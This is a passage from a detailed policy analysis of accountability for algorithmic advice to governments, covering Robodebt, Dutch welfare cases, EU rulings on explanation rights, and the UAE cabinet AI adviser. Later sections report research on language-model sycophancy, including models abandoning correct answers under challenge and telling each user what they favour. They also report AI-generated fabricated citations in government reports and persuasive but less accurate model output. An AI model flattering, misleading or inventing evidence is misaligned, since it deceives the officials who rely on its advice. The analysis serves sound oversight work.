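None of the scandals here demonstrates such a gap. Income averaging is simple division, and Ofqual's model was a fixed formula. The Dutch risk model did learn, but people had chosen to let it use citizenship, and people alone made the all-or-nothing rule that ruined families. A language model fits Matthias's description much better, since nobody at the supplier or in the department can predict exactly what it will write, though they can predict that it will sometimes be wrong. By Thompson's reasoning about common faults, whoever gives ministers its unchecked output can fairly be held responsible for that choice.

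The opposing view is that institutions have always held people responsible for things they did not personally do. Schmitz and Bryson describe a bargain in which officials give up much of their freedom to act on their own convictions and in return carry little blame for following proper instructions. Responsibility passes up to elected politicians, an arrangement they call a "useful fiction". Nobody fully understands how a colleague's mind works, so organisations check the colleague's work, and they can check an AI system's work too. In Schmitz and Bryson's example, an official who cannot explain how an AI system finds the disputed points in two documents can still read both documents and see whether it found them.

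This is persuasive for work that someone can check. Schmitz and Bryson go further and say that a bureaucracy can always do such checking, as long as people can read the inputs and outputs. That seems too optimistic for policy advice, because an official can understand every word of a savings forecast without being able to tell that it is wrong. Robodebt's projected savings looked sound for years. An institution can still decide in advance who will answer for such a forecast, but the decision is only fair if that person has a reasonable chance of getting the forecast right.

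### What a person needs before they can answer for a machine

Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance to watch for defects in how an organisation works and get them corrected. If they neglect this job, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the failure. He admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more hands.

Without **knowledge**, such an overseer would be a new crumple zone. The Three Mile Island operators answered for a reactor whose condition they could not see. Finn Pratt's signature on the Robodebt paper made clear who was responsible, but it was only as reliable as the assurances behind it. A signed warranty for an AI system's advice would have the same weakness unless the signer could see the system's inputs and test its outputs.

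**Control** means being able to correct the system or keep its output away from ministers. A department that rents a model from a supplier may have only the second power. Withholding the output might be enough for a single paper, but it would not fix a fault that recurs in every paper.

A real **power to refuse** is the hardest to provide, because it depends on what happens to people who use it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission blamed Withnell's conduct partly on an unrealistic timetable and pressure from above. The Nightly's *Kathryn Campbell among 12 public servants found to have breached the code* reports Leon's account that she ordered Robodebt to stop when ministers delayed, and that the government ended her appointment two weeks later. The code of conduct inquiry found instead that she had been too slow to stop it and had misrepresented the department's legal position to the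 Ombudsman. Both accounts could be true, but another secretary could still reasonably conclude that refusing is dangerous.

Using AI for more of the drafting could also leave fewer people who can refuse an instruction. Schmitz and Bryson point out that bureaucracies depend on officials with differing moral outlooks, some of whom will question an instruction or blow the whistle. An overseer who relied on those officials would receive fewer warnings from a department where software did most of their work.

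## Can the people affected challenge an algorithm's advice?

If nobody inside a government objects to a faulty system, the first people to notice the fault may be the ones it harms. Contestability, their practical ability to do something about it, has five parts:

1. **Notice:** they learn of the decision, and that an algorithm contributed to it.
2. **Reasons:** they learn enough about how the system reached the result to spot a mistake.
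3. **An independent reviewer:** somebody outside the agency looks at the case again.
4. **A remedy:** the reviewer can change the result or make the agency change it.
5. **Correction for everyone in the same position:** the agency also fixes the mistake for people who never complained.

A failure early in the list can make the rest useless, because people can't appeal a decision they don't know about. The fifth part helps the most people, because most of those affected never complain.

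Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, distinguish a duty that binds an agency from a right that the affected person can invoke. They read 49 documents on AI governance from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. A North Carolina document tells agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but expressly creates no enforceable right, so a resident who never gets the notice cannot use the document to demand it. Governments can also withdraw such duties easily. In 2024 the US federal government told its agencies to give people notice and a chance to opt out of AI, and in April 2025 it dropped both requirements.

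### Robodebt, from the letter to the tribunal

Australian welfare recipients could use a tribunal free of charge and with little formality, but Robodebt shows that such a tribunal can achieve little when other safeguards are missing.

Recipients got letters asking them to check their income online, but the letters did not explain that the department would average it if they didn't. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, writes that the details remained obscure even to the experienced barrister who ran the Federal Court challenges. Carney, a law professor, was one of the first tribunal members to rule against the scheme, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

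The department also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. It should have had evidence of a debt before demanding payment, but recipients had to disprove a calculation they had not seen, sometimes with five-year-old payslips.

The department made people go through two internal reviews before they could go to the tribunal, although the law required only one. It also often avoided making a formal decision, which left people with nothing to appeal against. Carney calculates that about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, or roughly 400 of the 794,000 false debts he counts. He puts the number of people with false debts at 526,000, which is more than the court counted when it approved the class action settlement. Nobody knows how many people won or gave up during the internal reviews, because the department did not label Robodebt cases and staff had to find the tribunal ones by hand.

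The tribunal worked fairly well for people who reached it. It ruled against the scheme in around 210 cases, and the government did not appeal any of them. This kept the rulings out of public view, because the tribunal heard first-tier cases in private and did not publish its reasons. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and a ruling that the department might have had to apply to everyone. Carney says the government chose not to appeal in order to avoid this, and that the Royal Commission found the same.

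The department could lose a case, comply with the ruling for that one person, and keep making the same demand of others. At its height the scheme raised 20,000 debts a week, so it took less than two hours to raise as many debts as the tribunal ruled against over the life of the scheme.

The courts were slow for a similar reason. Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, but the department reduced her debt to zero and the court never ruled on the scheme. Deanna Amato got a ruling that November, after the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. Carney points out that in 1977 the High Court settled a comparable dispute over unemployment payments within months.

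A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It can publish anonymised reasons, and its president must refer problems that affect many people to ministers and agencies. An agency has three months to report what it has done about a referral, but nobody can force it to fix the problem. The president made the first referral in December 2024, over how the department had assigned income to benefit fortnights. The advisory council that received it declined to hold an inquiry, although by then the department had paused recovery of the affected debts.

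The new system still depends on somebody bringing a case. From April 2022 a government computer system unlawfully cancelled some unemployment payments because officials had not updated it after the law changed. According to Carney, the tribunal never detected this. The ombudsman investigated, and the agencies accepted his recommendations (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF*, 2025).

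### When the court agrees with the agency

Dutch parents could take the tax authority to court, and many did, but they lost because the judges shared its reading of the law. The Council of State gave up the "all or nothing" rule only in October 2019, when it reinterpreted the existing law to let the tax authority set an allowance in proportion to what the parents had actually paid. In a 2021 review of its own conduct, the Council acknowledged that it had kept to the strict line for too long.

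Those earlier Dutch rulings against the parents were wrong, but lower courts generally followed them, and one ended Frans Weekers's attempt in 2012 to soften the repayments. An unsuccessful challenge can therefore strengthen a bad rule. In Australia, by contrast, the tribunal was right, but the department ignored it.

The parents also could not easily challenge the model that selected applications for checks, because they had no way of knowing that it had selected theirs or that citizenship was one of its indicators. Carney thinks people should not have an individual right of review against tools that only choose whom to investigate. He argues that selection by a computer does no more harm than selection by a human investigator, and that general regulation can deal with any bias. That is reasonable if an innocent person loses only an afternoon to the check, but under the Dutch rules a family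 could lose a year's allowance because a check found a missing signature.

### When a recommendation counts as a decision

An agency may be able to avoid review by calling a system advisory. Under a 1990 High Court ruling, people in Australia can generally challenge only a decision that is "final or operative and determinative". One system that is not reviewable for this reason is the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, which sorts unemployed people into streams of employment services. They must meet the requirements of their stream to keep their benefit, yet according to Carney they cannot ask the tribunal to review the sorting. In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the instrument.

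The EU Court of Justice took a broader view in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it made no decisions, since the lender decided whether to lend.

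EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person. The court ruled that producing the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation for a decision it had not made, and the lender could not have given one without knowing how SCHUFA worked out the score.

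This ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by adding an official who always follows the machine's advice. The law is less clear when the official follows that advice only most of the time. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, so the EU court did not have to say how much reliance is enough for the law to apply.

The same court ruled on the right to an explanation in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing about €10 a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, though telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claimed that the explanation would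 reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

An explanation of that kind would have exposed Robodebt quickly. Many recipients would have seen the problem at once if the department had explained in its letter that they owed money only because it had averaged their pay.

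In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court went further and ordered the government to give Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, access to the source code of BOSCO. This program checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills, and Civio had asked for the code after finding that it refused some people who were entitled to the discount. The government had withheld the code on grounds of intellectual property and security, and two lower courts had sided with it.

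Few claimants could do much with source code, but an expert can use it to find a mistake that affects thousands of people, most of whom will never complain. Source code would be less useful if the system were a language model, because it reveals little about why the model gave a particular answer.

### What Australia promised after Robodebt

For automated decisions in general, the Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework, with a path to review, plain-language explanations and access for independent experts to the algorithms (Recommendation 17.1). It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions (Recommendation 17.2).

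The Australian Government accepted both of the Royal Commission's recommendations for reform, in full or in principle. But the Commission had asked it only to "consider" acting, so accepting them did not commit it to any particular law.

The existing law is inconsistent. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 instances of legislation that let computers make decisions, some with safeguards and some without. The department received 41 submissions in a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). Of the 20 people who answered its survey, 18 thought it very important to be able to ask for a review, though the sample is too small to say much about public opinion.

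Carney thinks the department asked the wrong question when it invited views on how to balance openness against protecting sensitive information. The Royal Commission had attached no such condition, and he believes the omission was deliberate. He thinks the government should build its own systems if suppliers refuse to reveal how theirs work, even if that costs more. He also criticises the department for neglecting enforcement.

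The government did not commit itself to the Attorney-General's framework until July 2026. By early December the recommendations stood roughly as follows:

| What the Royal Commission wanted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One legal framework | Still under development |
| A clear path to review | Varies from scheme to scheme |
| Agencies disclose and explain automation | Of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate, 4 clearly disclosed in January that they did, as iTnews reported; from 10 December privacy policies must disclose some uses |
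| Algorithms open to experts | No general duty |
| A body to monitor and audit | No body yet has this role across government |

The government has also proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The regulator would meet recommendation 17.2 only if it could also audit the government's own decisions.

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to disclose automation, give people a fast right of review and let humans override high-risk decisions, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The Ombudsman would oversee a public register of automated systems. The government was still consulting on its own framework and so was unlikely to support the bill, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health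 care* (2026). The parliamentary tracker OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists no progress since the bill's introduction.

Chaney's supporters include groups for older and disabled people, who already deal with such systems. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), Patricia Sparrow of the Council on the Ageing objects to the government using automation today "and promising to work out the rules tomorrow".

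### Aged care and disability

Since November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much funding older Australians receive for care at home. An assessor visits the person and records their needs in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The program calculates a funding level from fixed rules, and the assessor cannot change the result.

A Senate inquiry heard that people had made 834 requests for internal review. Aged Care Guide (2026) reports that reviewers confirmed 92 results and changed or set aside 132, while 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed or set aside 59 per cent of the results they ruled on. This is not the tool's error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to ask for a review. But it is high enough to suggest that some people who did not ask may also have received wrong results.

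The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the health department had administered the tool unreasonably and had not complied with recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had published information about the algorithm that month, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce a result. He did not test whether the results were clinically right.

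The tool's testing is also in dispute. Aged Care Guide reports that senators learned the algorithm had never been trialled before its launch, while the department cites 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023. Both could be true, since the Ombudsman said those trials involved earlier versions of the tool.

The Ombudsman wanted officials to be able to substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate. The department only "noted" this. The government has promised a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027 and an independent review of the algorithm, due in the first half of that year. The Senate had already passed a bill to let assessors use their own judgement, but the lower house had not passed it by July. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee called for immediate legislation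 in late November. Yesil makes the fair point that an override would not repair the algorithm. It would help only people whose assessor noticed a problem and was willing to act.

The government's 2026 disability legislation allows computers to make decisions that involve discretion and judgement. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, warns that this will make those decisions harder to review. Carney is more hopeful about another part of the legislation, which requires letters to tell people if a computer made the decision. Notice and review are both part of being able to challenge a decision, and the legislation could easily improve notice while weakening review.

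Guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel says that a law authorising automated decisions must also name an office-holder, usually a minister or agency head, who is ultimately responsible for them. The law then treats the computer's decision as that person's own. This gives an applicant someone to hold responsible, but it does not mean anyone has looked at the case.

### Who can contest advice to a cabinet?

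Nobody notifies the people affected when an algorithm advises a cabinet, and cabinet confidentiality keeps them from seeing the advice. The SCHUFA ruling does not help them, because it concerned a score calculated from one woman's personal data, whereas a forecast of savings concerns a whole population. Welfare recipients can challenge the decisions officials later make about them, but by then the advice may be years old. To contest the advice itself, they need an institution that can review the earlier advice.

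Parliament can do this by questioning ministers and officials. The Senate inquiry into the aged care tool heard that the decision to remove the assessors' override dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Senators had traced the complaints to a policy choice made well over a year before the tool came into use, but only after hundreds of people had asked for reviews. They could not change the law without the lower house. Parliament may also be partly responsible for the mistake, as it was in the Netherlands.

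Auditors can investigate without a complaint. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* lists the aged care system as a possible audit subject. The office could examine whether officials had a sound basis for a savings estimate, though it does not judge whether a policy is a good idea. Such an audit would be closer to checking the advice than anything a tribunal does. Carney considers regular outside audits essential because he doubts that departments will correct themselves when a faulty system saves money. However, an audit usually comes after the decision, and the auditor can recommend changes but cannot order them.

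Courts can strike down actions that officials take on an algorithm's advice, but they are reluctant to review a cabinet's own decisions. In 1987 an Australian appeal court refused to review the federal cabinet's decision to nominate part of Kakadu National Park for the World Heritage list. Courts also mostly consider whether an action is lawful, not whether the advice behind it was good.

Carney imagines a future scheme with all of Robodebt's faults except its illegality, and doubts that anything short of a change of government would have stopped such a scheme under the old rules. He thinks later reforms have improved individual review but done much less about faults that affect everyone. If the cabinet had been told in 2015 that averaging needed legislation, and parliament had passed it, the same people would have received the same false debts, and the courts would probably have had to enforce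 them.

Human rights law can sometimes allow broader challenges. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union brought the case, so the challenge did not depend on anyone discovering that the system had flagged them. The court ruled that the legislation violated the right to privacy, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. Australia has no federal human rights act that would allow a similar challenge. Even in the Netherlands, a court could uphold a scheme based on a badly wrong forecast if the scheme did not violate anyone's rights.

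## How does advising a cabinet differ from deciding a welfare claim?

The clearest example of an AI cabinet adviser is in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, as well as the ministerial council that reviews policies and bills before the cabinet sees them. He wanted it to support decisions, analyse them immediately and give technical advice, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*.

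On 2 September 2026 the cabinet launched a more specific product, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter before the cabinet. They also compare it with practice abroad, make recommendations from an approved set of sources, and follow up on decisions. Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter written partly with AI, treats the product as a continuation of the 2025 project. The government did not mention the earlier system in its launch announcement, so the relationship between the two is unclear.

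The new system serves both the cabinet and the ministerial council that advises the cabinet. Ministers might therefore mistake the council's agreement with the system for an independent second opinion, when both opinions came from the same system.

At the same meeting, the cabinet approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions, meant to keep work going and speed it up. The government described the arrangement only as "a governed framework", which leaves unclear whether the system would draft the text of decisions ministers have already made or do something much closer to deciding.

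### Who is responsible in the Emirates?

Officials insist that people remain in charge. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said in January 2026 that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", though she was talking about AI in lawmaking, not the cabinet adviser (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). Participants in a government workshop discussed a similar principle, "humans lead and Agentic AI enables" (Al Jundi, *Strategic Government Workstream Enhances Readiness to Deploy Agentic AI and Support Decision-Making*).

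These statements establish who has the final word, but not which official must check a recommendation before ministers see it. Sultan Al Raisi, an AI policy specialist in a government training programme, supports the system but wants it to come with clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability, according to Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026).

The launch announcement did not name the model or supplier, and it included no test results or rule for keeping the system's output. It also did not specify whether ministers can see where the 32 advisers disagreed. The data company Presight helped the cabinet secretariat write a white paper on AI in lawmaking, according to Presight (2026), but that is not evidence that it built the adviser. Outsiders cannot tell how often ministers use the system or whether they have ever rejected its advice.

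Ministers may also have a reason to be seen using the AI adviser, because the government plans to assess them on how quickly and how well they adopt AI, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*. The Federal National Council, an assembly with 20 elected and 20 appointed members, is a weak forum for holding them to account because it can question ministers but cannot remove them. Even a well-designed adviser would not fix this.

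The practice is spreading within the country. In September 2026 Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, which governs the largest emirate, held its first meeting with an AI platform, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

### Diella and the ministers who use chatbots

Albania's "AI minister" is better known, but it is not really an adviser. In September 2025, the government presented Diella, a chatbot with a human-looking avatar, to parliament as a minister. It is meant to handle public procurement, and AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes it as likely to decide, at least in part, which bids win. That would make it much more like a system that decides welfare claims, because identifiable bidders would lose and could complain.

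Diella did not yet have that power in 2026. The prime minister, Edi Rama, said that work on the new procurement system was about to begin and that humans would still make the decisions, according to Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors are investigating senior officials at the agency that built Diella over allegedly rigged tenders, but that the investigation does not cover Diella's development.

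Informal use is probably far more common than either of these projects. Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. Earlier that year, New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. These questions are harmless, but a minister who asks a chatbot about a colleague's proposal gets advice that no department has checked.

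### Much of the advice has no correct answer

The casual worker in the Robodebt example owed nothing, and anyone with her payslips could prove it. A cabinet paper mixes factual claims like this with forecasts and value judgements. There is usually a right answer about whether a scheme needs legislation, even if lawyers argue about it. Any estimate of the scheme's savings is a forecast. Ministers have to judge whether those savings justify the hardship.

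A recommendation combines all of these, which can hide the value judgement. Imagine two ways of checking welfare payments:

| | Saving | People wrongly charged |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $500 million | 20,000 |
| Option B | $300 million | 2,000 |

Option A saves $200 million more and wrongly charges 18,000 more people.

$200,000,000 ÷ 18,000 ≈ $11,100 per person

On these figures, an adviser that recommends A in effect values sparing someone a false debt at less than about $11,100. An official might make the same choice without noticing, but a minister can ask the official about it, and the official's department has a known outlook. With 32 AI advisers assessing different kinds of impact, the weighting could come from an instruction, from the way the software combines their reports, or from the model's training. Ministers could accept the recommendation without knowing that it put a dollar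 value on avoiding a false debt.

### Ministers find out late, if at all

A welfare agency can check a sample of its decisions within weeks, but a cabinet makes too few decisions, and they differ too much, for this to work well. If one adviser gives bad advice 5 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, they would make about 500 and 1,000 mistakes over 10,000 similar claims, and the difference would be clear. Over 50 cabinet decisions, the expected numbers are 2.5 and 5. If mistakes are independent, the worse adviser has about a one in nine chance of making two or fewer, and the better one has about a one in ten chance of making five or more. A year's record could easily be too short to show which adviser was worse.

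That calculation also assumes that everyone learns at once which advice was bad. Robodebt took more than four years to collapse. When a policy disappoints, its supporters can blame how officials carried it out, and nobody sees what would have happened under the option ministers rejected.

Running the adviser on old proposals would give quicker results, but they could be misleading. For example, a language model asked about the 2015 Robodebt paper was probably trained on accounts of the scandal.

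### Persuasive writing and missing facts

People can at least compare a risk score with other numbers, but an algorithmic cabinet adviser produces an argument, which can persuade ministers whether or not it is sound. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts and evidence, but the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Ministers know more about politics than most of these participants and may be harder to persuade, but they also read briefs on many subjects they know little about, where a dense page of apparent evidence is hard to resist.

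Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. The most important flaw in the Robodebt paper was that it did not describe averaging, though it also contained a misleading sentence. A fact-checker who tested every figure would not have found the omission.

Summarising creates more opportunities to lose information. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined nearly 5,000 summaries by ten models. The models often dropped the limits on a finding, for instance by turning a result about the patients in one study into a claim about all patients. Their summaries were almost five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly, and asking the models for accuracy made them do it more. Newer models may well do better. Still, Social Services' lawyers put their warning about averaging in the kind of cautious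 wording that a summary can lose.

A cabinet's mistakes can also harm many more people. An official who misreads one claim harms one household, and the next official may get the next claim right. A cabinet that approves a bad rule can get every affected case wrong in the same way, and a national policy may affect millions of people. An adviser that also sits on every federal board could repeat a single misunderstanding across a whole government.

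### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user or say what the user seems to want to hear. It comes partly from training, because people tend to like agreement and developers adjust models to produce more of the answers that people rate highly or prefer in comparisons.

*SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three leading models of the time changed their answers to questions about mathematics and medicine when challenged. They did so in 58 per cent of cases. In most of these they corrected a wrong answer, as a good adviser should. But in about 15 per cent of all cases they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, and challenges that included a citation were the most likely to cause this. If an adviser changes its answers this easily, the quality of its final answer depends on whether the minister was right to begin with.

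Policy questions, like requests for personal advice, often have no answer that can be checked. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In further experiments, people who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right, rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. Ministers' satisfaction with an AI adviser would therefore be a poor test of whether it flatters them.

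The tendency can change without the user doing anything. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its standard tests and a trial with users had given good results, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. All these measurements are from 2025, so they are weak evidence about any particular model at the end of 2026, but the commercial incentive to please users remains.

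Human officials also slant their reports towards what their boss already believes. The economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) that subordinates have a reason to do this if their rewards depend on the boss's opinion of their work. Training a model on users' ratings creates much the same incentive.

An official can have reasons to resist pressure to please a minister, such as professional pride, a legal duty or the fear of an inquiry in ten years' time. Software has none of these reasons, but it is much easier to test. A department can give it the same proposal twice, once as the minister's favourite idea and once as a rival's, and compare the replies, which it could not do with a deputy secretary.

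A system that advises a cabinet also serves several ministers, and it may give each the answer they favour. If they consult it privately, the finance minister may hear that a scheme is too expensive and the welfare minister that it is good value. Each would then arrive at the meeting with what looks like impartial support.

### Invented evidence in government reports

Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises unemployed people who miss their obligations. The system had unlawfully cancelled some payments. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a judgment in Deanna Amato's case, which had helped to end Robodebt, and misspelled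 the judge's name.

A corrected version in October dropped 14 of the 141 references and disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte and the department maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood, and they may be right, since much of the review concerned the computer system itself. But if the recommendations did not depend on the references, then the references were there mainly to make the report look authoritative.

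In May 2025, a US commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and including other cabinet members published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies it cited did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written the paper listed under her name. The Washington Post then found markers associated with ChatGPT in some references. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the file, without confirming that anyone had used AI. NOTUS also reported that the commission had misdescribed some real studies. This is a more serious problem for a cabinet, because a quick check that the references exist would not reveal it.

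Later that year journalists found false citations in another Deloitte report, a health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador that had cost nearly C$1.6 million.

Outsiders found all these mistakes because the reports were public. An expert who could recognise a fake book attributed to a colleague will never see a cabinet submission, and the officials who do see it have only days to comment. Restricting an advisory system to approved sources, as the Emirati government says it does, should make invented references rarer, but it would not stop the system from misreading a real source or leaving one out.

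### The case for an AI adviser

None of this shows that cabinets would be better off without AI. The people who let Robodebt through had no AI adviser, and the normal process failed at almost every step.

The Social Services submission contained 51 proposals, and ministers relied mostly on summaries. An AI adviser could read everything in full and compare each proposal with the statute book and earlier papers on the same subject. In February 2015 Scott Morrison signed a minute recording advice that the scheme would need legislation, but the cabinet paper in March indicated that it would not. A system with both documents could have flagged the contradiction in seconds, so that ministers could ask what had changed. The United Arab Emirates already has some of the foundations for this in a map, described by Middle East AI News, that links federal and local laws, court rulings, official procedures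 and public services.

False alarms would be a nuisance, but probably a tolerable one. Say that 2 of the 51 proposals have a real legal obstacle, and that the system catches 90 per cent of real obstacles and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound proposals:

Real obstacles flagged: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

Sound proposals flagged: 49 × 0.10 = 4.9

Lawyers would have to recheck about seven proposals, and most of the warnings would be wrong. That might take a few days' work, whereas Robodebt cost the government a net $565 million.

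The benefit depends heavily on what the system can read. If it had been given only the final Robodebt paper, it would have lacked the same information as the ministers. It would need earlier drafts, legal advice and other departments' objections, and some departments would resist sharing them. The officials who removed mention of averaging from the paper could also have kept it out of the material given to the system.

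An AI adviser also would not have been afraid of Malisa Golightly, because it has no career to risk by repeating an unwelcome warning. Sycophancy weakens this advantage, since a model may withdraw the warning when someone senior pushes back. A department could reduce that risk by running the legal check automatically, before anyone argues with the model.

An AI adviser might also help ministers question each other. A minister who doubts a colleague's figures now has to rely on a half-page comment from officials who may have had little time to write it. The minister could instead ask the AI how the savings would change if a tenth of the debts turned out to be false, and get an answer before the meeting.

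If a government keeps the same version of the model and everything officials gave it, investigators can put the original question to it again years later, then change one document and see whether the advice changes. This is better evidence than the model's own explanation of its reasons, which may be false. It also relies less on people's memories. Witnesses to the Robodebt investigations could not remember who had deleted a piece of legal advice from a letter.

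Speed is a more doubtful benefit. Sami Abdelnour, an AI expert interviewed in 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات*, argues that the Emirati system saves time by running its analyses simultaneously instead of passing a file from team to team. He thinks this leaves officials more time to discuss the options. But people also raise objections during those handovers. Social Services staff spotted the flaw in Robodebt because another department had to show them the idea.

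### Which welfare lessons apply to a cabinet?

The lessons about how advice reaches ministers carry over best. Those that depend on an individual case carry over worst.

| Lesson from the welfare cases | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with enough knowledge and control must answer for the output | Fully | Ministers cannot check most advice themselves |
| A legal objection must stay with a proposal until someone resolves it | Fully | The Robodebt objection disappeared on its way to the cabinet |
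| Human approval alone is weak protection | Fully | Ministers have little time and get slow feedback |
| Counting errors shows whether a system works | Partly | It works for law and arithmetic, but poorly for forecasts and not for value judgements |
| Outside experts should be able to examine the system | Partly | They can test the software, but cabinet papers are secret |
| Complaints can reveal a fault | Partly | They arrive only after the policy has begun to hurt people |
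| People should get notice and reasons | Not at all for the advice | They can get both only for later decisions about them |
| People should be able to appeal to a tribunal | Not at all for the advice | The cabinet has not yet decided anyone's case |
| A statute must authorise the computer to decide | Not at all, if it only advises | The rule would matter again if software began to issue decisions |

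## What oversight would an AI cabinet adviser need?

The paper that misled Australian ministers about Robodebt would have been just as misleading if a machine had written it, so the remedies proposed for cabinet papers are a good starting point for supervising an AI cabinet adviser. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made six recommendations about New Policy Proposals, the costed items in a budget submission. The first four apply to every proposal. The last two apply only to measures for checking welfare payments, and bind Social Services and Services Australia, the successor to Human Services.

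| No. | What it requires | What happened with Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| 15.1 | A statement of whether the policy needs a change in the law to operate lawfully, separate from whether the spending does | Officials had outside legal advice, but only on the spending |
| 15.2 | Any legal advice on that question goes with each version sent to other departments or ministers | Social Services' advice of December 2014 did not reach the cabinet committee |
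| 15.3 | If there is such advice, a statement of whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed it and agrees | The Solicitor had not advised on averaging |
| 15.4 | Checklist wording that makes clear what the advice is, which risks it covers and who gave it | Human Services staff could simply state that no legislation was needed |
| 15.5 | A record of the assumptions and data behind the figures | The savings depended on averaging, which the paper left out |
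| 15.6 | The Department of Finance gets that record, so that it can test the costing | Other departments commented on a paper that did not describe the method |

The government accepted five of these outright. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), it accepted 15.2 only in principle because it thought short summaries of the legal issues would help ministers more than the full legal advice. It also sensibly added to 15.1 that if officials cannot work out whether the law must change, they should say so clearly in the proposal.

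In February 2026 the department, which runs the cabinet process, told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that recommendations 15.1 to 15.5 had been implemented. The Commission reported no status for 15.6. Ministers presumably now get summaries of legal advice, since that is what the government agreed to. They are more likely to read a summary than the full advice, but a summary can leave out a cautiously worded warning like the one about averaging. Attaching the full advice would take almost no effort, and an AI adviser could read it even if no minister did.

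### A compulsory legal opinion

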